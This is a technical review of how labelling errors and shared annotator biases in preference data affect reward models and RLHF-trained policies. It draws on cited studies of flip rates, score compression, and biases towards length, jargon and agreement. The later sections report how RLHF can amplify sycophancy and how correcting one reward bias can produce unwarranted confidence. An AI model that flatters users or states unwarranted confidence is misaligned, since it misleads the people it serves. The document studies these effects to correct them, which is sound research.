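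The number of classes also matters. With 100 random labels per clean one, about 89% of the MNIST labels are wrong, but the errors are spread over nine digits. The correct digit is still the most common, at 10.9% of labels against 9.9% for each wrong digit. With two classes, all the errors fall on the one wrong class. A random label is right half the time, so replacing a share ρ of the labels at random gives a flip rate of ρ/2. The same 100-to-1 mixture gives a flip rate of 49.5%, and a dataset would need about 10,000 times as many labels as a clean one to make up for the errors.

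When 50% of two-class labels are flipped at random, the labels carry no information about the truth, and a model can learn nothing from any number of them. Van Rooyen and Williamson put the corresponding limit for three classes at two-thirds of labels wrong, and for ten classes it is 90%. The finding that neural networks can cope with 89% wrong labels therefore does not apply to preference pairs, which have only two classes. If 60% of preference labels are wrong, a model trained on them learns the opposite of the true preference.

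Even at the same share of random labels, a two-class task is harder than a ten-digit one. When noise is heavy, telling the correct digit from one particular wrong digit takes about a fifth as many labels as telling the two classes apart, because four-fifths of the random labels in the digit task fall on the other eight digits and don't affect the comparison.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors concentrated on one wrong digit. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, they gradually increased that digit's share of the noisy labels. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the wrong digit was almost as common as the correct one. In all these tests, the wrong label could depend on the true digit but not on the particular image, so a badly written 7 was no more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one.

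### Data quality in scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to a standard law for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text:

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. Q is 1 for clean data and 0.75 if a quarter of the samples are corrupted. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. They motivate the law by effective sample size and include the (1 − 2η)² rule as the special case for flipped labels.

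Subramanyam and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, each with three dataset sizes and seven levels of corruption, from none to half of the samples. In each corrupted sample, they replaced half the tokens (words or parts of words) with blank padding for English-to-German translation and with random tokens for ordinary text prediction. Corrupting half the samples raised the loss in text prediction by 0.30 at 100 million tokens, 0.13 at a billion and 0.09 at 10 billion. The damage shrinks because the learning curve flattens, so losing the same proportion of data makes less difference. They cite a similar pattern from Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that moderate noise in translation shifted the learning curve without changing its exponent.

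In Subramanyam and colleagues' experiments, corrupting half the samples was like losing half the data in text prediction, which one doubling of the dataset would make up for, and like losing 38% in translation. These figures come from dividing the fitted exponent γ by β, which was also small, to get about 1.0 for text prediction and 0.7 for translation. Subramanyam and colleagues instead compare γ itself, which was only 0.40 for text prediction and 0.17 for translation, with the values of 1 or more that the theory of effective sample size suggests. They conclude that models are more robust than the theory predicts. The comparison is misleading because γ describes how quality affects the loss, while the theoretical values describe how it affects the amount of useful data.

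Making up for randomising half the labels in a two-class dataset would take four times as much data. Corrupted text may be less harmful because each damaged sample kept half its tokens, and because a model can learn to recognise padding and ignore it, whereas a flipped label looks exactly like a correct one. The exponents from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to preference data, although the pattern of a roughly constant proportional loss fits the classical result.

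Subramanyam and colleagues also describe a version of the quality score that combines noise with coverage, repetition and the use of synthetic text, though their experiments varied only the noise. They show that this version can reproduce a 2025 law by Chen and colleagues, in which densely clustered, repetitive data count as low quality. A single score is convenient for predicting average loss, but a dataset with many wrong labels could get the same score as one that lacks whole categories of examples.

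### When errors depend on the input

Annotators make more mistakes on difficult examples, so the average flip rate can be a poor guide to how much data a project needs. Suppose 60% of examples are easy and always labelled correctly, while the other 40% are hard and have a flip rate of 40%. The average flip rate is 16%, and the table gives 2.2 times as much data for that rate. But the easy examples need no extra data, and the hard ones need 25 times as much.

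A varying flip rate also changes which mistakes a model learns to avoid. In the customs example, a rule's mistake on a traveller with flip rate η adds 1 − 2η to the rule's expected disagreement with the search results. A mistake on a hard example with a flip rate of 40% therefore counts a fifth as much as a mistake on an example that is always labelled correctly. A model too simple to fit every example will tend to get the hard ones wrong.

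Tests on noisy labels can hide the damage. If p is the model's true accuracy and η the average flip rate, the relation in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) takes this form for two classes:

measured accuracy = η + (1 − 2η)p − 2 · cov(flip rate, correctness)

The last term is the covariance between an example's flip rate and whether the model gets that example right. It is zero when label errors are independent of the input, leaving the simple formula for measured accuracy. Suppose a model gets all the easy examples right and 70% of the hard ones, for a true accuracy of 88%. The simple formula gives a measured accuracy of 76%, but the actual measured accuracy would be 82%. If the model then improved to 80% on the hard examples, its true accuracy would rise by 4 points but its measured accuracy by only 0.8 points. A developer could easily dismiss this improvement as chance.

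Once the flip rate passes 50% on some inputs, even unlimited data can lead to the wrong answer. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of input, a and b, which both belong to the positive class. Kind a makes up 10% of the data and has a flip rate of 60%, and kind b makes up the rest and has a flip rate of 48%. The correct rule, which calls both positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls only b positive disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will therefore tend to pick the wrong one, although fewer than half of all labels are wrong, and more data makes this mistake more likely.

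Theorems on errors of this kind need stronger conditions. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that some losses tolerate flip rates that vary from input to input, but only if a perfect classifier exists for the clean data. No such classifier exists under the Bradley-Terry model, because some people choose the lower-scoring response without making a mistake. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) lets errors depend on both the input and the true label, and bounds the gap between a classifier trained on noisy labels and one trained on clean labels. The gap is negligible if the noise is small and the sample is large, but it can be large if the noise is heavy.

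Errors chosen by an adversary are the worst case. Angluin and Laird cite a 1987 result by Kearns and Li for a setting in which an adversary controls some of the examples as well as their labels. No algorithm can guarantee success if the share of examples the adversary controls is at least as large as the error rate the learner hopes to achieve. For example, a learner with enough data can get its error below 1% when 10% of labels are flipped at random, but no amount of data can guarantee that when an adversary controls 10% of the examples.

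### The assumptions behind these results

The (1 − 2η)² rule depends on four assumptions, and preference data can violate each of them:

- Errors are independent of the input and of one another. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, explicitly leave out labelling errors that depend on the input. In the ibuprofen example, a confident tone misleads many annotators on the same pair.
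- Each example has one true label. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) calls a loss noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels produces a classifier that matches the true labels as often as one trained on clean labels. That definition doesn't apply when two careful people prefer different answers and neither is mistaken.
- Test data resemble the training data. Angluin and Laird warn that a rule learned at one customs post might not work elsewhere. A reward model has to judge responses from a policy that changes as training proceeds.
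- Average accuracy is the measure of success. If a model is wrong about every example of a one-in-10,000 case, its average accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

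## Do reward models tolerate randomly flipped labels as classifiers do?

Randomly flipping 30% of the training labels leaves a reward model's rankings mostly intact, much as it would the predictions of a two-class classifier with plenty of data. It has a larger effect on the differences between scores, which shrink. Lower confidence matters little for a classifier as long as it still picks the right class, but a reward model's score differences also determine how strongly training pushes the policy towards one response and away from another.

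### Flipping 30% of the labels

In 2024, Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Chatbot Arena votes), starting from four language models: one with 350 million parameters, one with 1 billion, and two versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion. With 30% of the labels flipped, the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy on held-out pairs, with a median of 93%. Chat and safety scores on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, changed little until the flip rate reached 40%. Shen and colleagues concluded that all four datasets were "extremely noise invariant".

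Percentages of peak accuracy make the result look better than it is, because guessing already gives 50%. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, a coin toss "keeps" 71% of it. A stricter measure is the share of the accuracy above chance that survives. If P is the peak accuracy and f the fraction of it that the model keeps, this share is

(f · P − 0.5) / (P − 0.5)

Shen and colleagues plot the peak accuracies but do not list them, so the table tries four plausible values.

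| Assumed peak accuracy | Share of peak that a coin toss keeps | Above-chance accuracy kept, worst case (78.9% of peak) | Median case (93%) | Best case (95.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 9% | 70% | 80% |
| 70% | 71% | 26% | 76% | 84% |
| 75% | 67% | 37% | 79% | 86% |
| 80% | 63% | 44% | 81% | 88% |

A typical reward model therefore lost between a fifth and a third of what it had learned, rather than 7%. The worst case was the base version of Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, which lost more than half whichever of these peak accuracies is used. Random mistakes in the test labels do not change this fraction, because they shrink the distance from 50% by the same factor for both the peak accuracy and the accuracy after flipping.

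The (1 − 2η)² rule from classification roughly predicts how much accuracy reward models lose. At a flip rate η of 30%, a dataset is worth 16% of its original size. When Shen and colleagues trained on parts of each dataset, 10 to 25% of the data was generally enough for 95% of the full accuracy, though PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. Flipping 30% of the labels should therefore reduce peak accuracy by about 5% on most datasets, and by more on PKU-SafeRLHF. The measured drop was 5 to 8% on UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena votes, and 6 to 15% on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF it was 7 to 21%, more than the rule predicts. Shen and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of the excess could be chance, but the reward models may also have memorised some of the flipped labels.

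On accuracy, then, reward models tolerate flips about as well as classifiers with two classes.

### Why the ranking survives

Shen and colleagues explain the tolerance using the probabilities that the reward models assign to the chosen response. As the flip rate rises, these probabilities drift towards 0.5, but few cross it. The models' predictions therefore become less certain while usually still ranking the same response higher.

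The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. If annotators follow the formula and someone then flips a share η of their labels, the chance that a label favours A over B becomes

P(label favours A) = η + (1 − 2η) · σ(score difference)

If A is better, this stays above 50% at any flip rate below 50%. A reward model with unlimited labels on the pair would still score A higher, but it would underestimate the difference:

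| Flip rate | True difference of 1 becomes | True difference of 3 becomes | True difference of 5 becomes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 3 | 5 | none |
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Randomly flipped labels compress large differences between responses more than small ones. At a flip rate of 30%, no response can win more than 70% of its comparisons, so a slightly misleading answer and a dangerous one can look almost equally bad next to a good one.

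Compression can even reverse the order of responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose four answers have true scores of 6, 4, 3 and 0. Annotators compare the 6 with the 0, the 4 with the 3, and the 3 with the 0, and 30% of their labels are flipped. The fitted differences are 0.84, 0.37 and 0.76. This places the 6 0.84 above the worst answer and the 4 0.37 + 0.76 = 1.13 above it, so the reward model ranks the 4 above the 6. More labels on the same three pairs would not correct the order. Labels that compare the two answers directly would, but preference datasets rarely compare the same response twice, so a reward model has to rank most responses through chains of this kind, with similar responses as the links.

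An ordinary classifier does not have this problem, because its prediction for one photograph does not have to add up with its predictions for two others. Including the flip rate in the formula used to fit the scores can correct the problem. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer. With the right flip rate and enough labels, the fitted differences return to their true values. But the flip rate is hard to estimate with only one label per pair.

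Shen and colleagues found that the probabilities approached 0.5 fastest for HH-RLHF and the Chatbot Arena votes, and suggested that the HH-RLHF labels might have been noisier to begin with. Similar responses could also explain the HH-RLHF result. Shen and colleagues measured many more pairs of similar responses in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, and such pairs would have small score differences even if every annotator were careful.

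*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. The accuracy of a model based on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30% and fell to chance only at 50%. But the model's average score difference between chosen and rejected responses had halved at a flip rate of 16.3%. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the difference halved at 32.6%.

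The DeBERTa figure is plausible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which predicts that a score difference of 3 halves at a flip rate of 15% and a difference of 1 at 23.5%. The Gemma figure is not plausible, because even the smallest differences should halve by a flip rate of 25%. Gemma's scores were probably not the best fit to its labels, perhaps because training stopped early or the model memorised individual pairs.

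The same experiment suggests that a reward model's rankings can change even when its accuracy is stable. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model's preference reversed on 11% of pairs. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at a flip rate of 50%. Labels flipped half the time contain no information about length or anything else, so the preference for longer responses must have come from the network or its earlier training.

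### Calibration and the size of rewards

A reward model is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average difference between the predicted and actual percentages. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the UltraFeedback labels, this error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so the noise appeared to improve the model.

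The fall shows that the original model was overconfident. Flips would have made a well-calibrated model underconfident. At a true score difference of 3, the better response should win 95% of comparisons with clean labels, but a model fitted to labels with a 30% flip rate predicts 68%. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can reach zero calibration error by always predicting the average label, which is useless for ranking. Dividing all the scores by a constant also reduces overconfidence, without sacrificing data or changing the ranking.

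The shrinking of score differences matters most when a policy trains on the scores. At β = 0.1, a flip rate of 30% shrinks a difference of 1 to 0.37, so training multiplies the odds of the better response by about 42 instead of 22,000. A developer can partly compensate by lowering β, but no single β corrects every difference, because a difference of 5 shrinks sixfold and a difference of 1 less than threefold. Best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking, so flipped labels hurt it only where they change the order.

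Results from Pan and colleagues fit this distinction. They flipped labels in three training sets and compared 17 methods by how far the predicted scores were from the original labels. Standard training had the highest squared error on all three. Their reward models scored single responses instead of comparing pairs, so the result does not carry over exactly to pairwise models. It still shows that a measure sensitive to the size of scores can reveal damage that a ranking test would miss.

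### From reward models to policies

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested how noisy preferences affect the policy itself. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and continuing helpful conversations from Anthropic's data. For each prompt, a language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight responses, grouped into four pairs. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the true preferences. Gao and colleagues then corrupted these preferences and used them to fine-tune the smaller model with DPO.

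They produced errors in three ways:

- **Random noise** flips each preference with the same probability.
- **Stochastic noise** draws each label from the Bradley-Terry formula after dividing the score difference by a constant γ. A larger γ produces more errors, mostly on close pairs.
- **Gaussian noise** adds a random error to each response's score before comparing the two, to imitate an inaccurate reward model.

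They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model preferred the fine-tuned model's response to the original model's. Below a noise rate of 30%, each 10 points of added noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the fine-tuned model still won more than half the time. At 50%, where the preferences are completely random, it won less than half the time, so training had made the model worse.

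The (1 − 2η)² rule predicts this bend, because each further 10 points of noise increases the amount of data needed by more than the last. Large datasets also help to explain the success at 45%. If Gao and colleagues used all 93,000 training entries for the summarisation task, they had about 370,000 pairs, equivalent to about 3,700 clean pairs at that flip rate. A project with 10,000 pairs and the same flip rate would have the equivalent of only 100.

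Stronger regularisation did not reduce the damage. Gao and colleagues raised β to keep the policy closer to its starting point and, in separate runs, raised the dropout rate, the share of units switched off at random during training. Higher dropout significantly lowered the win rate.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the accuracy of DPO and SimPO, a related method, drops rapidly as the share of flipped labels rises. The probability of a flip in these experiments depends on the pair, so the result does not necessarily contradict the tolerance that Shen and colleagues found for uniform flips.

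The loss may add to the problem. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) judges robustness by a "redescending" property, meaning that a flipped pair should have less influence as it becomes less plausible. Under the logistic loss, a label instead has the most influence when it contradicts a preference the model has learned well. Correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh that influence, but a large model that trains on the same pairs repeatedly may learn the individual mistakes.

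*PaTaRM* (2025) compares a standard Bradley-Terry reward model with one trained by a new method. With 50% of labels flipped, the standard model fell to chance, while the new one remained much more accurate. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about which response is better, so the remaining accuracy must come from what the underlying language model had already learned. The new method also reached a higher peak with 10 to 20% of labels flipped than with none. *PaTaRM* attributes this to mild noise disrupting superficial shortcuts, but comparing peaks from different runs can also produce a small advantage by luck.

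### What "25% noise" means

Two experiments that both report 25% noise can differ greatly in how many labels are wrong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used labels that rate preference strength on a seven-point scale, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). To test a method that learns the boundaries between these levels, the study replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn uniformly at random. A random level has a three-in-seven chance of keeping the preference's direction, the same chance of reversing it, and a one-in-seven chance of being a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels therefore reverses about 11% of preferences and turns about 4% into ties.

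*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated comparisons. For some of them, the researchers redrew the probability of preferring one option from between 40% and 60%, so about half of the labels on those comparisons favour the worse option. The noise level is the share of comparisons changed this way.

| Experiment | What 25% noise would mean | Equivalent flip rate | Value of the data under the (1 − 2η)² rule |
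|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | reversing 25% of the labels | 25% | 25% |
| Gao and colleagues, random noise | reversing 25% of the gold reward model's preferences | 25% | 25% |
| Afsharrad and colleagues | replacing 25% of the labels with random levels | 12.5% | 56% |
| Luo and colleagues | turning 25% of the comparisons into near coin tosses | about 12.5% | 56% |

The 2026 results look much like those of 2024 once replacement rates are converted to flip rates. Afsharrad and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on HelpSteer2, and its average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% without added noise. Accuracy fell to 80.4% with 25% of the labels replaced (equivalent to flipping 12.5%), 75.7% with 50% replaced (25% flipped) and 72.2% with 75% replaced (37.5% flipped). The model thus kept 89%, 75% and 65% of its accuracy above chance. The median reward model of Shen and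 colleagues kept 70 to 81% with 30% of the labels flipped.

When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced 25% of the labels, their reward model's accuracy fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench but barely changed on RM-Bench, where it was 65.5% with the noise and 65.4% without it. Their statement that performance at this noise level "matches the clean baseline" therefore fits the RM-Bench result but not the RewardBench one. The RewardBench loss might be chance, because accuracy varied by almost as much in another of their tests without following the amount of noise. In that test, which changed labels in a milder way, accuracy was 80.8% with 75% of the labels changed and 84.6% with all of them changed.

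In that milder test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down. They call this "systematic" noise, but a coin toss decides the direction for each label, so it is random error in the sense used here. Moving a label one level can change the strength of a preference, turn a slight preference into a tie, or turn a tie into a slight preference, but it cannot reverse a preference. The test shows that the method tolerates imprecise ratings of strength, but it does not show that the method tolerates annotators who share a bias.

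Luo and colleagues found that more noise led to higher regret, which is the reward lost by picking the response with the highest learned score instead of the truly best one. Their training sets contained only 16,384 comparisons between two options, so the experiment tests the theory in a simple case and provides little evidence about language models with millions of pairs.

### Errors that measure the score difference

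The theory of random flips in classification treats every error as a loss. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors also carry information. The chance that an annotator picks the lower-scoring response is 1 − σ(score difference), so errors gather on close pairs, and how often they occur shows how close the pairs are. If a share s of annotators prefers A, the score difference that fits best is

score difference = ln(s / (1 − s))

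The best-fitting score difference is 0.41 when 60% of people prefer A, 2.2 when 90% do, and 4.6 when 99% do. When everyone prefers A, no finite difference fits best, because the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. The loss per label is 0.31 at a difference of 1, 0.13 at 2, and 0.00005 at 10.

Perfectly consistent labels therefore leave the scale of the scores undetermined. Suppose every annotator prefers the accurate ibuprofen answer to a clumsier but equally accurate one, and the clumsy one to the answer that wrongly says the drugs never interact. These labels establish the order of the three answers, which is enough for ranking, but not that the clumsy answer is nearly as good as the best one and the false answer far worse. Doubling every score keeps the order and lowers the loss. So does moving the clumsy answer's score closer to the false one's, if the scale is also stretched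 enough.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove a version of this for graded preferences. If a set of scores and boundaries places every training example at its correct level, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by a constant greater than 1 lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. In their experiments, scores kept growing during training but settled once the researchers added a penalty on large boundary values.

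The same thing can happen when annotators are inconsistent, because most datasets have only one label per pair. Without a conflicting label for the same pair, a network large enough to order every training pair as labelled can keep widening the gap between the two responses' scores. Similar pairs with opposite labels limit this only while the network treats them alike. This kind of memorisation could explain the reward model's overconfidence in the calibration test.

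The undetermined scale also complicates Afsharrad and colleagues' comparison of their method with a standard Bradley-Terry model. On RewardBench, their model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for the standard model. On those pairs, the worse response led by an average of 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the standard model. The number of errors does not depend on scale, but the smaller lead may partly reflect the penalty, which shrinks all of their model's scores. Dividing each lead by the model's typical score difference would make the comparison fairer.

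Uniform flips set a scale for the rewards, but that scale doesn't reflect how much better one response is than another. If annotators are perfectly consistent and someone flips 10% of their labels uniformly at random, the better response wins 90% of the comparisons in every pair, however close the two responses are. A reward model trained on all pairs of the three ibuprofen answers would therefore space them evenly. In ordinary Bradley-Terry data, about half the annotators would pick the clumsy answer over the best one and almost none would pick the false answer, so the spacing would reflect the true differences.

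The stochastic noise that Gao and colleagues used preserves this information. Dividing every score difference by γ leaves data that still fit the Bradley-Terry model, so the order of the four answers in the earlier example would survive. Smaller differences still take more data to detect, and when choices are close to 50/50, the amount needed grows with γ². For the summarisation task, raising the noise rate from 30% to 40% required raising γ from 1.75 to 3.9, which implies about five times as much data, compared with four times under the rule for uniform flips. This similarity may explain why Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in harm between types of noise at the same noise rate, even though the errors fell on different pairs.

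Gao and colleagues found that removing doubtful pairs helped against some types of noise but not others. They kept only pairs on which the gold reward model gave one response at least an 80% chance of winning, a score difference of 1.4 or more. This discarded over half the data but improved the policy under stochastic and Gaussian noise, because most errors were in the discarded pairs. It did not help against uniform flips, which are equally common at every score difference. Developers have no gold reward model, so a real filter would wrongly keep or discard some pairs.

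A high disagreement rate therefore doesn't always mean the data is bad. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula differed from noise-free labels on 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons, slightly more than the 30% in the test by Shen and colleagues. The trend observed without noise persisted, with a slightly looser fit. In the paper's theory, noisy labels need more comparisons to produce the same trend, which is consistent with the idea that this noise delays learning without changing its result.

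Luo and colleagues prove a bound on regret that is tighter when few prompts have near ties between the best response and its rivals, because clear preferences make it easier to pick the best response even from inaccurate scores. Without this condition, the bound grows with the cube root of the squared error in the scores, so a squared error of 0.001 allows a regret of about 0.1, ignoring constants. As preferences become very clear, the bound approaches the squared error itself, which is 0.001 in this example.

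By contrast, the bound on the error in the scores grows with c, the largest score difference the theory allows. For the Bradley-Terry model, the bound contains the factor 1/[σ(c)(1 − σ(c))], which is about 5 when c is 1 and about 150 when c is 5. The factor grows because labels on very unequal pairs are almost always the same, so they give little information about how unequal the pairs are. If the true difference is 5, there is about an even chance that 100 annotators would all choose the better response, and a difference of 50 would then fit their labels even better than the true one.

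## Which labelling errors remain however many labels are collected?

A reward model trained on enough labels learns what annotators choose on average. It still ranks the better response first if the only errors are random flips, because that response wins most of its comparisons. But if annotators share a taste unrelated to quality, the worse response can win most of them, and extra labels only reinforce the wrong ranking.

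### A shared taste for length

Suppose the longer of two responses is slightly worse, with a true score 0.5 lower. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 38% of annotators would choose it. Now suppose every annotator also likes length enough to add 1 to the longer response's score. Their choices then reflect

apparent difference = true difference + shared taste = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5

and 62% of them choose the worse response. The fitted difference approaches 0.5 as labels accumulate. After 100 labels on the pair, the estimate will usually fall between 0.1 and 0.9, and after 10,000 between 0.46 and 0.54. It becomes more precise without moving towards −0.5.

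Majority voting makes these errors more likely. A single label is right 38% of the time, but the majority of 11 labels is right only 20% of the time, and the majority of 101 only 0.6%.

The supervised results assume that errors are independent of the input and of one another. Here the error depends on which response is longer, and all the annotators favour the longer one. The flip rate on this pair is 62%, and more data can't correct a flip rate above 50%. But the preference for length reverses only fairly close pairs. If the longer response were worse by 3, it would appear worse by 2, and the better response would still win 88% of comparisons instead of 95%.

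A policy trained on these scores can end up almost always writing the kind of response that labellers preferred by only a modest majority. At β = 0.1, a score difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the longer response by e^5, or about 148. A policy that wrote the longer response half the time before this training would write it 99% of the time afterwards.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They prove that light optimisation increases sycophancy if responses that agree with the mistake receive a higher average reward than responses that correct it. They trace such a reward gap to bias in the annotators' choices. The increase also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the original model's responses that agree with the mistake, so it is small when the original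 model almost never agrees.

### Why checking annotators against one another does not help

In the length example, two annotators agree 53% of the time, but someone who ignored length and always picked the better response would agree with the others only 38% of the time. A project that dismissed whoever disagreed most with their colleagues would dismiss this person first.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias, which standard agreement checks would not remove. For example, if a project pays by the item, all its annotators may skim long answers.

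Experts can share shortcuts too. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that specialists sometimes judge citations by quick heuristics, and that many projects never tell annotators which criteria to apply. A pharmacist might catch the false claim about ibuprofen but still give credit for a reference that does not support the answer. The paper suggests clear rubrics and tools that show the relevant passage of a cited source.

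### How strong the shared tastes are

The table below lists how often people chose the response with more of a given feature, among pairs that differed in it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) supplies both figures for length. The Stack Exchange labels reflect readers' upvotes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) supplies the figures for structure and jargon. The figures for agreement follow from results in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), after removing ties. The last column converts each share into the score difference that would produce it if the responses were otherwise equal.

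| Feature | Labels | Share choosing it | Equivalent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.23 |
| Longer | Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.39 |
| Structured, such as a list | Skywork training data | 65.5% | 0.64 |
| Contains jargon | Skywork training data | 54.4% | 0.18 |
| Agrees more with the user | HH-RLHF | 58.8% | 0.35 |
| Agrees more with the user | Chatbot Arena | 58.9% | 0.36 |
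| Agrees more with the user | Community Alignment | 52.5% | 0.10 |

All these averages are smaller than the taste of 1 in the worked example. A taste of 0.3 can reverse the preference only in pairs whose true difference is below 0.3, so the response wrongly chosen is only slightly worse. Some of the preference for longer answers is also legitimate, because they may contain more of what the user needs.

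*JudgmentBench* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. Its annotators chose the output of higher constructed quality 66.9% of the time, and length was associated with about 66% of that advantage over chance. But the better outputs also tended to be longer, so the annotators may have been responding to quality. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Most pairs in that data differ little in length, so a preference for longer responses would have little effect on the labels.

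Bharadwaj and colleagues separated style from content by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the correlation between a feature and people's choices averaged −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward models favoured lists about as much as people did, and chose the more flattering answer about as often. But they chose answers with more jargon or vagueness far more often than people did, and for these two features their choices differed from the human majority's in over half of cases.

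A reward model can therefore acquire a systematic error that its annotators do not make. If thorough answers often contain jargon, annotators who choose them for their thoroughness also create a correlation between jargon and being chosen. Collecting more pairs of the same kind preserves that correlation. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which the exaggerated response is rejected, and the share of cases where the model contradicted the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. They describe the original training labels as human, but the collection includes sources such as OffsetBias, whose pairs come from AI models, so the 65.5% for structure does not measure human taste alone.

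### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with the user is not always a fault either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to assess whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of validation items. In HH-RLHF, the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries.

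For valid factual claims, where rewarding agreement is usually right, the margins were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning annotators slightly preferred the response that agreed less. Another million votes collected in the same way as Chatbot Arena's would probably preserve its preference for agreeing with these invalid claims. Using different annotators or instructions might change that preference. However, the three datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

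Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people prefer flattery. They add that a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could still learn a general link between agreement and reward. The mechanism is the same as with jargon.

### Confident tone and the trouble with removing one bias

Evidence on confident tone is less direct. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines assertiveness bias as favouring answers stated with strong confidence over hedged ones, but it tests AI judges. The researchers made its examples by altering human-labelled pairs, so the results do not measure how often human annotators made this mistake.

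An experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that at least one reward model allows unwarranted confidence, a bias that appeared when training penalised long responses. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens of response. The penalty made responses shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, whereas confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels without it.

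More test labels would not reveal whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish the two, even if the tester knows every response's true score. The new bias shows up only in what the retrained policy writes. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with the reported evidence needed to rule it out. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the new policy's responses, along with correctness.

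Such biases are also hard to prevent during collection. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a chatbot arena run by the French government, treats many style effects as tendencies of human judgement rather than annotation mistakes, and suggests studying and correcting them after the votes have been collected.

### When annotators want different things

Some pairs have no single right answer. One example is the earlier pair of ibuprofen responses, where one explains the facts and the other sends the user to a doctor. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer the facts and 20% always prefer caution. Two annotators picked at random then agree 68% of the time, which the earlier formula converts into a flip rate of 20%, even though none of the labels is wrong. The supervised results assume one true label per example, but here the right label depends on who is asking.

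Cleaning such a dataset by majority vote can erase the minority preference. With three annotators per pair, the cautious answer wins 10% of the time, and with 101 it practically never wins. Keeping every individual label preserves the split, but a single reward model still has to give each response one score. The best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of the factual answer. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the factual answer by about a million, so a policy that started from even odds would almost never write the cautious answer for anyone.

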